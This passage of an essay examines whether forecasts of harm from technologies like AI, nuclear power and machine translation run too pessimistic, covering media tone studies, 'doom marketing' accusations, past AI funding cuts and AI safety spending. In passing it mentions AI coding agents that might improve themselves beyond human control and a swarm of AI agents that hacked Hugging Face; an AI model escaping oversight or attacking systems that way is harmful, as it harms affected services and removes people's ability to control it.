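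Dupuy is right that ignorance of the future doesn't favour optimism. New knowledge creates dangers as well as solutions. Around 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs as a safe replacement for the poisonous and flammable gases then used in refrigerators. Someone assessing the risks of refrigeration just before then would have overestimated the danger of poisonous leaks, but would not have foreseen the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer.

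Still, Deutsch's argument works fairly well against forecasts of a particular harm. Once people know about a problem, some of them look for a solution, so new discoveries are more likely to reduce it than to make it worse. The argument is much weaker against an estimate of all the harm technology will do, because that has to include dangers nobody has thought of. It is also weak against forecasts of a disaster that may arrive before the solution does.

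### Why forecasts can be too bright

The people who know most about a new technology are often its developers, who usually profit if it goes ahead. They also influence what everyone else knows, as the industry did when it paid for most of the research on leaded petrol.

Developers can be too optimistic without being dishonest. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* argues that several well-established biases will impair people's judgment of the risks from AI. They include overestimating one's control and sticking with a failing approach because one has invested so much in it.

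Pessimists have interests too. Experts on a danger seem more important when the danger is large, and news media may prefer frightening stories. Tetlock also thinks that a fondness for one big idea can lead people toward either pessimism or optimism, and gives "doomsters" and "boomsters" as examples in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

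People may also underestimate the dangers that seem hardest to fix. Dupuy cites an English researcher who concluded that a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it thinks there are solutions. That conclusion roughly fits the finding that frightening messages work better when they tell people what they can do.

A review that looks only at predictions leaves out the harms that nobody foresaw. It will usually include many predicted disasters that never happened, which makes forecasters look gloomy. CFCs were in use for more than 40 years before anyone predicted what they would do to the ozone layer, and such a review would miss those years of misplaced confidence.

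### Forecasts checked 25 years later

Very few long-range forecasts are precise enough to show whether they were too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored some that were. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely national borders were to change.

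The forecasters' estimates for new nuclear powers were too high by 2 percentage points on average, and by 6 points over 25 years, when the actual rate was 12%. Their estimates for border changes were too low by 2 points on average. The overestimate for nuclear weapons could reflect sleepwalk bias, since governments worked hard to stop the weapons from spreading, or the forecasters may have misjudged which countries wanted them.

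Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in nuclear weapons overestimated the danger of nuclear proliferation less than other forecasters did. When specialists put the chance that a country would acquire nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to exaggerate the danger because it made their own field seem more important.

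The groups were small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round anything below 5% down to zero. An average error of 2 points is therefore weak evidence of bias in either direction.

People can also underestimate how quickly a small risk adds up. A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes a 63% chance over a century, but someone who averages the yearly risks will still call it 1%. When these forecasters gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, their estimates for longer periods usually rose by less than a constant risk would imply.

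In 1997 the specialists gave an average probability of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, but that is little evidence that either group was too pessimistic. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, the true risk could have been 5% a year, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack would still be about 28%.

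Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to judge, because only survivors can look back on them. If 100 civilisations each had a 50% chance of destroying themselves, about 50 would survive, and historians in all of those would find that every past prediction of extinction had been wrong. They might conclude that their forecasters were too gloomy, even though about half of the civilisations were gone. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence, because people survive to count them.

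## Do news media favour threats when they report on AI?

People often hear forecasts about AI through the news, so news media could make experts as a whole seem gloomier than they are. Readers click slightly more often on negative headlines. But in most studies, coverage of AI has been mixed or mildly positive, and only a small part of it has been about human extinction.

### What readers click on

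The best evidence about clicks comes from Upworthy, a website known for headlines designed to spread on social media. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different visitors at random, and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 variations of headlines and other material. Its main results come from the 12,448 trials that compared at least two different headlines.

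In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 people who saw the headline. All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so the trials show that wording affects clicks, but they can't show whether readers would rather read about a disaster than a cure.

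Robertson and colleagues found that words associated with fear slightly lowered the click rate, though they had also expected these words to raise it. Joyful words lowered it too, while sad words raised it, and the result for anger was inconclusive. They suggest that fear may affect public sharing more than private clicking. That would fit the climate experiment in 63 countries, where the gloomy message increased people's willingness to share a post more than any other message did.

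The trials therefore support the idea that bad news attracts readers, but not that threats do. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asserts that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators exploit this in a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings". The claim about audiences may be true of films or social media, but the Upworthy data give it little support.

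The trials also ran on a single website, which marketed itself as positive, between January 2013 and April 2015. The researchers sorted the stories by topic, but technology was not one of the topics. They used a dictionary to identify negative words, and the most common were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". A complaint that a chatbot is awful at spelling and a warning that AI could kill everyone might each add one negative word to the count, though readers may react to them very differently.

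Even at Upworthy, editors did not simply write what readers preferred. Their headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

### What editors publish

Studies of the tone of AI news report percentages of quite different things. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had coders read articles that three American newspapers published in the year before ChatGPT came out. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, rated only headlines and subheadings. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to find articles that mentioned harm from AI and sort the harms by type. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to rate articles from 12 newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East.

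| Study | Period | Articles counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 about AI in three US newspapers | 46% stressed benefits, 37% costs |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 2025 | 498 about AI in Danish companies | 47% positive, 32% neutral, 21% negative |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 to October 2024 | North American articles that mention harm from AI | 6.7% mentioned existential risk |
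| Piper and Pearman | January 2022 to September 2024 | Articles about AI in four North American newspapers | 33% negative |

The American newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, all from before ChatGPT, were cautious about AI, but mostly because it did not work well enough. More than half of the 208 articles mentioned its shortcomings. Only five mentioned mass job losses, a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. This kind of pessimism is closer to predicting that AI will fail than that it will do harm. About four in ten articles compared the present with the future, and the vast majority of those were optimistic, expecting AI to get better in at least some respects.

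The Danish study counted some articles as negative that did not express alarm about AI. For example, coders classified the headline "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as negative, although it warns companies against using too little automation. About 21 of the 107 negative articles were mainly about companies that used AI little or not at all. Tone also varied by type of publication. In trade media, 54% of articles were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in national news media.

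The 6.7% figure for existential risk applies to coverage of AI's negative impacts, not to all AI coverage. Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries and found 16,312 that reported a negative impact. About 7% of those, or roughly 1,180, mentioned existential risk, a category that included loss of control over AI and AI-driven nuclear war. If none of the other articles mentioned it, that is less than 3% of the full collection. The researchers could not read most articles behind paywalls, so the figure may be different for newspapers that charge their readers.

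Less extreme threats get much more space. In a companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), 31% of the American articles that reported harm discussed malicious uses such as disinformation and cyberattacks. AI safety and failures, a category that combines very different worries, appeared in 20% of them. In this category, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning ones focused on extinction and loss of control.

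Older research also found little pessimism. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. It also cites a review of 30 studies, which found that most coverage was positive and treated AI as an economic story. Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI.

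Coverage may have become darker since then. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), the share of Wall Street Journal articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. But the Journal also published far more about AI overall, so the figures don't show that a larger share of its AI coverage was about risk. None of the studies in the table covers 2026, when the heads of AI companies were calling for slower development.

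A count of positive and negative articles can also miss a message that discourages people from acting. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. The newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but the most consistent theme was that AI's impact was unavoidable, even if nobody knew where it would lead. Readers who believe this have little reason to try to change the outcome, so a warning may be less likely to prevent the harm.

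### How a taste for bad news can coexist with good coverage

The Upworthy trials tested only the choice of headline, while the content analyses also reflect which stories reached the editor and whom the reporter called. An editor could choose the most negative headline for every story and still publish mostly good news, if most of the stories start with a company's announcement.

An article's tone seems to depend heavily on whom it quotes. In the American newspapers, 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted no such people. Some of this difference is probably due to the subject, since an article about a product launch is likely to quote the people launching it. But companies can also influence the tone by supplying ready-made material. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media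 in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that most news about science was positive, and cites earlier research in which exaggerated news tended to follow exaggerated academic press releases.

Newspapers can also be negative overall but less negative about AI than about other subjects. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of AI articles in North American newspapers were negative, compared with 41% of articles that were not mainly about AI. In the other three regions, 13–15% of AI articles and 15–25% of other articles were negative. North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely than those in the other regions to draw a cautionary lesson, but this gap shrank to 5 points after adjusting for their more negative tone.

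That comparison is less precise than it looks. The prompts in the paper's appendix are about how each article portrays AI, which is an odd question to apply to an article that barely mentions it. Still, the finding is plausible, because much of the rest of a newspaper is about wars, crimes and political disputes.

The effect on clicks is also too small to turn a rare subject into a dominant one. Suppose that three of every 100 articles about AI are about extinction, and that each has three more negative words in its headline than the others. At Upworthy's rate, each would get about 7% more clicks, which would raise their share of all clicks from 3% to 3.2%. To get a quarter of all clicks, each would need about 11 times as many readers as an ordinary article. A few sensational articles may get that many, and a study that counts articles instead of readers would not show it.

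### Who supplies the threats

Some of the most alarming predictions about AI come from the companies that build it. In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused them of "doom trolling" in response to an Anthropic report about AI coding agents that might improve themselves beyond human control. He asked readers to imagine Ford warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but saying it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

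Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they think their products might cause widespread harm. If they do, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

This leaves out a company that believes in the danger, expects its rivals to continue regardless, and thinks it can make the outcome safer by taking part. That belief is very convenient for an AI company, but it can be sincere. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew their business posed grave risks, and carried on. Another replied that those companies hid the harm, while AI companies advertise it. Both have a point, and together they show that a profit motive can lead a company to conceal a danger or to publicise it.

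In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused OpenAI of "AI panic marketing", on the grounds that a product that might end the world sounds powerful. She was harder on campaigners, who she said sell alarm for a living, and called this "Panic-as-a-Business". She also blamed prestigious publications for spreading the alarm, but her main examples, in the New York Times and TIME, were opinion pieces by people who were already campaigning or warning about AI. Editors can therefore give a predicted threat a large audience by publishing opinion pieces, even if no reporter has made the prediction.

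There is some evidence that AI companies use danger in their publicity. Landymore's *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) describes an Anthropic commercial that alludes to catastrophe. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous, then released it without any disaster. The column compares this to Anthropic restricting its Mythos model in 2026, but concedes that the evidence about Mythos is unsettling, since the model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems.

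The accusation has itself become a popular story. PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) is a broadcast interview with Newport, and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such distraction among newspaper readers. The headline of Serazio's commentary in Fortune, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), puts the threat first, although the commentary is about salesmanship. An editor can thus use extinction to attract readers to an article that is sceptical of the people warning about it, and a study that counts mentions of extinction may include that article.

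### Why a useful warning can still be true

A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. A locksmith gains when people worry about burglary, which is a good reason to check the crime figures rather than rely on the locksmith's word. If AI companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, their warnings are not evidence either way, and it makes sense to ask people with less to gain.

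Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also argues that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Weiss-Blatt's own article partly supports him, since it quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talking in 2016 about an AI that attacks people. OpenAI already existed then, but it was years away from selling a chatbot.

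Academics have interests too, but a company's wish to sell chatbots is a poor explanation for what they believe.

Alexander's conclusion that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false" goes further than his evidence. The evidence counts strongly against the idea that companies invented the danger, but less against the suspicion that they believe in it and talk about it most when doing so suits them.

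AI executives and researchers may give journalists milder forecasts than they give in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, according to Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness*. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account, and the article suggests that his resignation was part of a coordinated effort.

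### Whether coverage changes the forecasts

News media can make expert forecasts seem gloomier than they are by quoting only the most pessimistic ones. Suppose ten experts honestly estimate the risk of a disaster at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Their average is 10.6%. If a newspaper quotes only the three highest estimates, the average its readers see is about 27%.

Media incentives change the forecasts themselves only if some experts give different numbers because of the coverage they expect. The content analyses can't detect this because they cover only what newspapers printed. Researchers would need to know what the same experts would have said without an audience.

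An experiment could help show whether publicity changes experts' forecasts. Researchers could ask a few hundred experts for the probability of several kinds of harm, after telling a random half that a newspaper would print their answers under their names. The other half would answer anonymously. If the named experts gave higher probabilities, the prospect of publicity would be inflating forecasts. If they gave lower ones, as Coxon's account suggests, it would be making experts more cautious. If the two groups did not differ, gloomy coverage would more likely be due to which experts journalists choose to quote.

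Researchers could also use past forecasts to test whether media attention makes experts more pessimistic. They could compare experts who made many forecasts before becoming regular media guests with similar experts whom journalists never called. Both groups would have seen the same progress in AI, so if only the guests became more pessimistic, that would suggest that attention had changed their forecasts. But journalists may call people who are already becoming more alarmed, so researchers would have to check whether the change began before the invitations. For forecasts about the next year or two, they could also check whether the guests had become less accurate.

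An indirect effect would be harder to rule out. Experts read the news, and an expert who keeps seeing estimates of 20% and 50% may come to think that 5% is too low. The newspaper's choice of whom to quote would then change the forecasts, even though nobody had exaggerated to get into print. Researchers could test for this by showing one group of experts all ten estimates and another group only the three highest, then asking both groups for their own estimates.

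## When pessimism takes money and people away from a technology

Research funders also read forecasts, and they can respond to a gloomy one by ending a grant, so a forecast of failure may fulfil itself. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success if its funder stays and 5% if the funder leaves, and the funder will leave if the published forecast is below 30%. A forecast of 50% would be accurate, and so would a forecast of 5%. If the forecaster published 5%, the project would probably fail, and the forecaster would seem to have predicted a failure that the forecast itself had made more likely.

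Three publications from 1966 to 1973 have a reputation for driving money and people away from AI research. The best evidence on whether they did is when funding fell and what happened where people continued the research.

### Machine translation

In the 1950s American military and intelligence agencies began paying for research on translating Russian by computer. In 1964 they and the National Science Foundation set up an advisory committee, ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, ALPAC (1966), found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" after $20 million of public spending. It also found no shortage of human translators. The committee admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden success, and it wanted research on language and computers to continue as science.

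According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, American government funding for machine translation then largely disappeared for about twenty years, and researchers learned to keep quiet about an interest in it. But some funding had ended before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, reported that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years. Some work also continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

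Researchers in Canada, France and Germany also carried on, as Hutchins recounts in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (2005). The US Air Force started using a system called Systran in 1970. In 1976 the European Commission adopted it too, and Canada began translating weather reports by computer. So within ten years of the ALPAC report, machine translation was useful to readers who accepted rough text or needed only one narrow subject. ALPAC had considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian. It printed output from four systems as evidence of failure, and Hutchins thinks one of them was a forerunner of Systran.

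The committee was right about the quality of the translations, though. One of its samples, from a Russian text on space biology, translates "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translates "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Georgetown's director told *Science* that freely usable translation was four or five years away. If he meant translation of any text, his forecast was worse than the committee's.

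A different method eventually improved general translation. In the late 1980s a group at IBM dropped grammatical rules and had a computer learn from a large collection of translated text. Few such collections existed in digital form in 1966, and the computers of the time could not have processed them. More money for the old rules would probably not have helped much. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed borrowing from code-breaking and information theory as early as 1949, so the money might have kept people in the field who would have tried statistics sooner, but there is no good way to check this.

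### The book that killed neural networks

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The best-known early one was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Office of Naval Research funded from the late 1950s. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections have severe limits. For example, such networks cannot in practice tell whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots.

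The book offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with several layers, and called testing this judgement an important research problem. But people took the book as proof against neural networks in general. Minsky said in 1981 that it had ended a literature of several thousand papers. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert compares the usual version of the history, in which he has a role, to a fairy tale.

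Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed people who had been there, and their dates don't fit that version well. A group at the research institute SRI gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had already moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt wasn't offering a large practical benefit. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and Congress soon required military research to show a military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

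Minsky and Papert may still be partly to blame. They wrote the book partly because they thought money was being wasted on neural networks. Their main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so funders could have heard the criticism years before the book came out.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people read so much into the proofs because a rival approach was on the rise. Symbolic AI, which has a computer manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, had the support of the Pentagon's research agency ARPA and far better access to computers. In 1976 two of its leaders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence in its favour, but few people were being paid to develop a competitor. Pessimism about neural networks thus helped produce the lack of results that then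 seemed to justify it, which is the clearest self-fulfilling step in any of the three cases.

A few researchers kept working on neural networks, including Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States. In the 1980s back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers, revived the field, and today's leading AI models are such networks. So Minsky and Papert's guess was wrong, and the approach that funders had abandoned worked, unlike the one they had abandoned in machine translation.

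It is harder to say how much the pessimism delayed progress. Marshall Yovits, who had managed the Navy's funding of Rosenblatt, thought building a large perceptron in the 1960s would have been pointless because the necessary chips did not exist. But the mathematics could have improved without those chips, and a few more well-paid mathematicians might have found a good training method sooner.

### The Lighthill report

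Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months on it. In the volume the Council published, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), he accepted that automation and computer models of the brain had made some respectable progress. He was much more dismissive of the work meant to connect them, which he called "building robots". According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he forecast that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology, and people would abandon the work in between.

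Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that the Lighthill report set off a massive loss of confidence that lasted a decade in Britain. Edinburgh was one of the country's two main centres, but its AI department had only four academic staff by 1979 (Williams, 2024). Bundy, who was a young researcher there, says in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the report led to drastic cuts around the world. Howe's view that the effect was smaller in the United States is more plausible, because American funders were already demanding practical results for their own reasons.

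The Council had doubts before Lighthill wrote his report. Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and its senior researchers were quarrelling badly enough for the Council to hear about it. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the Council's worries about cost, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Council gave the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. If a funder helps to shape a gloomy forecast and then cuts spending, the forecast may be more an excuse for the cuts than their cause. It can still do damage, because other funders and universities don't know that the funder influenced it.

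Some of the work that survived in Edinburgh helped end the funding shortage. David Warren's version of the programming language Prolog strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which alarmed the British government into starting its own programme in 1983. The department then grew from four academic staff to fifteen.

Lighthill made a good technical point about what he called the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets bigger, the number of possibilities to search can grow so fast that a faster computer barely helps. But his forecast about the field was poor. In 1998, 25 years after the report appeared, Edinburgh merged its departments of AI, cognitive science and computer science into one school.

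### Nuclear power

A forecast of harm can also reduce how much of a technology gets built, because people who fear it may refuse to allow it. Nuclear power is the usual example, but American utilities had already begun cancelling reactors before the industry's most famous accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, after which growth slowed sharply. High interest rates also made any ten-year construction project very expensive.

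Fear and cost are hard to separate because fear can raise costs. Frightened voters want stricter rules, and a new rule halfway through construction can force builders to tear out finished work. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, in a 2020 study of American reactors, found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, if engineers and supervisors were waiting for an approval or redoing a design. South Korea, which kept building similar reactors, brought its costs down over time, so the American increases were not inevitable. But nobody has a convincing figure for how much of them fear caused.

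The effect is easier to isolate in Germany, because its reactors were already running. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the German government closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, and the last three shut in 2023. Fear of nuclear power was the main reason, though Germans had been arguing about a phase-out for decades. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared how German power plants ran with how they would probably have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

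The size of that estimate is plausible, though it depends on a model of the electricity market. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that generating electricity in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour with coal, 3 with gas and 0.07 with nuclear power. Air pollution causes most of the deaths from coal and gas. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, replacing it with coal would kill roughly 200 people a year, and replacing it with gas would kill more than 20. Even if the nuclear figure were thirty times too low, nuclear power would be safer than gas. Modern coal plants with good filters do less harm than these averages suggest, and none of the figures includes climate change.

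Germany also built a great deal of wind and solar power, which kills hardly anyone. Defenders of the reactor closures can point to this, but the country could have used that power to close coal plants first. The warnings about reactors reduced the risk of a German nuclear accident, but they also led to deaths from coal smoke.

### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

Geoffrey Hinton, already one of the most famous AI researchers, said at a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He was pessimistic about the career because he thought it obvious that software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

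Some students took this kind of forecast seriously. In a Canadian survey published in 2019, about a sixth of the medical students who would otherwise have put radiology first said anxiety about AI had led them to rule it out. In a British survey the following year, 49% of medical students said AI made them less likely to consider the specialty. The surveys can't separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of everything else students were hearing about AI, and they didn't track which specialties the students chose.

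Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, more than almost all other specialists. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the health service had nearly 30% fewer radiologists in 2024 than it needed. Someone who avoided radiology on Hinton's advice in 2016 probably gave up a secure and very well-paid job.

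The advice did little to fulfil itself because the number of training places limits how many radiologists there are. If 150 students compete for 100 places and a sixth of them lose interest, the remaining 125 are still enough to fill every place. The forecast would have reduced the supply only if hospitals had believed it and closed programmes, or if it had put off many more students. The programmes might have lost some of their best applicants, which a count of filled places would not show.

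Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His five-year deadline had passed in 2021, and radiologists were still in demand in 2025, a year before his ten-year deadline. This demand counts against his career advice more than his forecast about software, because radiologists also talk to doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Software can become better at reading many kinds of scan without taking over the job, and if it makes each scan cheaper, doctors may order more of them.

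### A scenario and a share price

Investors can act on a forecast much faster than students can. In February 2026 the investment newsletter Citrini Research published a fictional report dated June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the laid-off workers spend less, and companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI, until unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. Westenberg's *Everything is (going to be) awesome* reports that IBM's shares then fell 13%, and that software and payments companies lost more than $200 billion in value in a single day, "apparently because a Substack post called upon them by name".

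The explanation is too simple, at least for IBM. On the day IBM's shares fell, Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's mainframe customers rely on. CNBC linked the fall to that announcement. Investors were also dealing with new American tariffs from the weekend, so the day's prices reflected all of this news.

One way to separate the causes is to compare companies that the scenario named with similar ones that it did not. If, for example, the named payments companies fell 6%, similar unnamed ones fell 4%, and the whole market fell 1%, being named would explain about 2 percentage points of the fall. Another 3 would be due to something that affected the whole industry, which could be the scenario's general argument or other news about AI. The times of trades would also help, but less for a text that appeared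 over a weekend, when American exchanges were closed.

Even if the text did cause the fall, that would not show that investors believed in a crash in 2028. Some may have sold because they expected others to sell, and some because they had learned something from the text. The economist Noah Smith called the piece a "scary bedtime story" and complained that it had no explicit economic model. But he also noted that the analysts who followed Visa and Mastercard had apparently not thought about AI disruption until a blogger described it. If that's right, part of the fall was a late correction rather than a panic.

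The scenario could fulfil itself only if lower share prices changed what companies do. A software company whose shares have dropped might lay off staff and buy AI to protect its profits, which is the loop Citrini described. It might also find it harder to raise money for new products. One bad day in the market is unlikely to cause much of either, and selling shares in a payments company doesn't slow AI down.

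Westenberg worries more about people than prices. She argues that talented engineers who become convinced of catastrophe will leave AI, give up or try to cash out early. Her post has no figures on how many have. A fair count would also include people who joined the field because the same forecasts frightened them.

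## When fear of a technology attracts money

A frightening forecast can also bring money to a technology, both to make it safe and to build it before a rival does. Someone who hears that advanced AI could kill everyone may fund research on controlling it, or may decide to build it before someone worse does.

### How much goes to safety

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, gave the field about $400 million in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient and ten smaller funders together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and could give $1.8 billion in 2026. Several of the 2026 figures are guesses, and the totals include some money twice because funders pass it to one another.

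| Spending | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All AI safety work | 2017 | About $9 million |
| AI safety grants from effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar | 2019 | About $40 million |
| AI safety grants from the main philanthropic funders | 2025 | About $550 million |
| AI safety grants from the main philanthropic funders | 2026 (expected) | About $1.8 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 (expected) | $720–740 billion |

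Some of the 2026 money is for safety only in a loose sense. About $250 million of it would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, for what the foundation calls AI resilience. Fortune (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads this work. According to OpenAI, the work includes independent testing of AI models, but also preparing for epidemics and protecting children who use AI.

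Companies do safety research too, but they rarely publish how much they spend on it. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives a range of 6% to 12%, but the 12% seems to be Anthropic's figure for research led by AI.

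*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that was for research, and the July week was typical, safety work would use about $300 million of computing power a quarter. Both assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that one company's safety spending could be comparable to all philanthropic funding for safety.

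Spending on building AI is far larger. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the plans of the four companies in the table, and International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that most of the money is going to AI. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day, so a year of philanthropic safety grants would cover less than one day of their spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres cost much more than researchers and some safety research runs in them. But the ratio is about 400 to 1, so correcting for this would still leave a very large gap.

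### Did warnings bring the safety money?

Pessimistic forecasts about AI have clearly attracted money in some cases. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter on the subject.

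A forecast also persuaded Coefficient, but well before most of the public had heard it. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it became interested in AI risk about ten years ago, when other people found the subject weird. Its staff thought a disaster was unlikely but so serious that it deserved attention. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the organisations it had helped to start. The next summer, after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to analyse the breach. Berger says such organisations would not exist without philanthropy.

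The jump in 2026 also happened because AI has made some worried people very rich. The Next Web reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. This money came from the AI boom, though warnings may explain why some of them want to spend it on safety.

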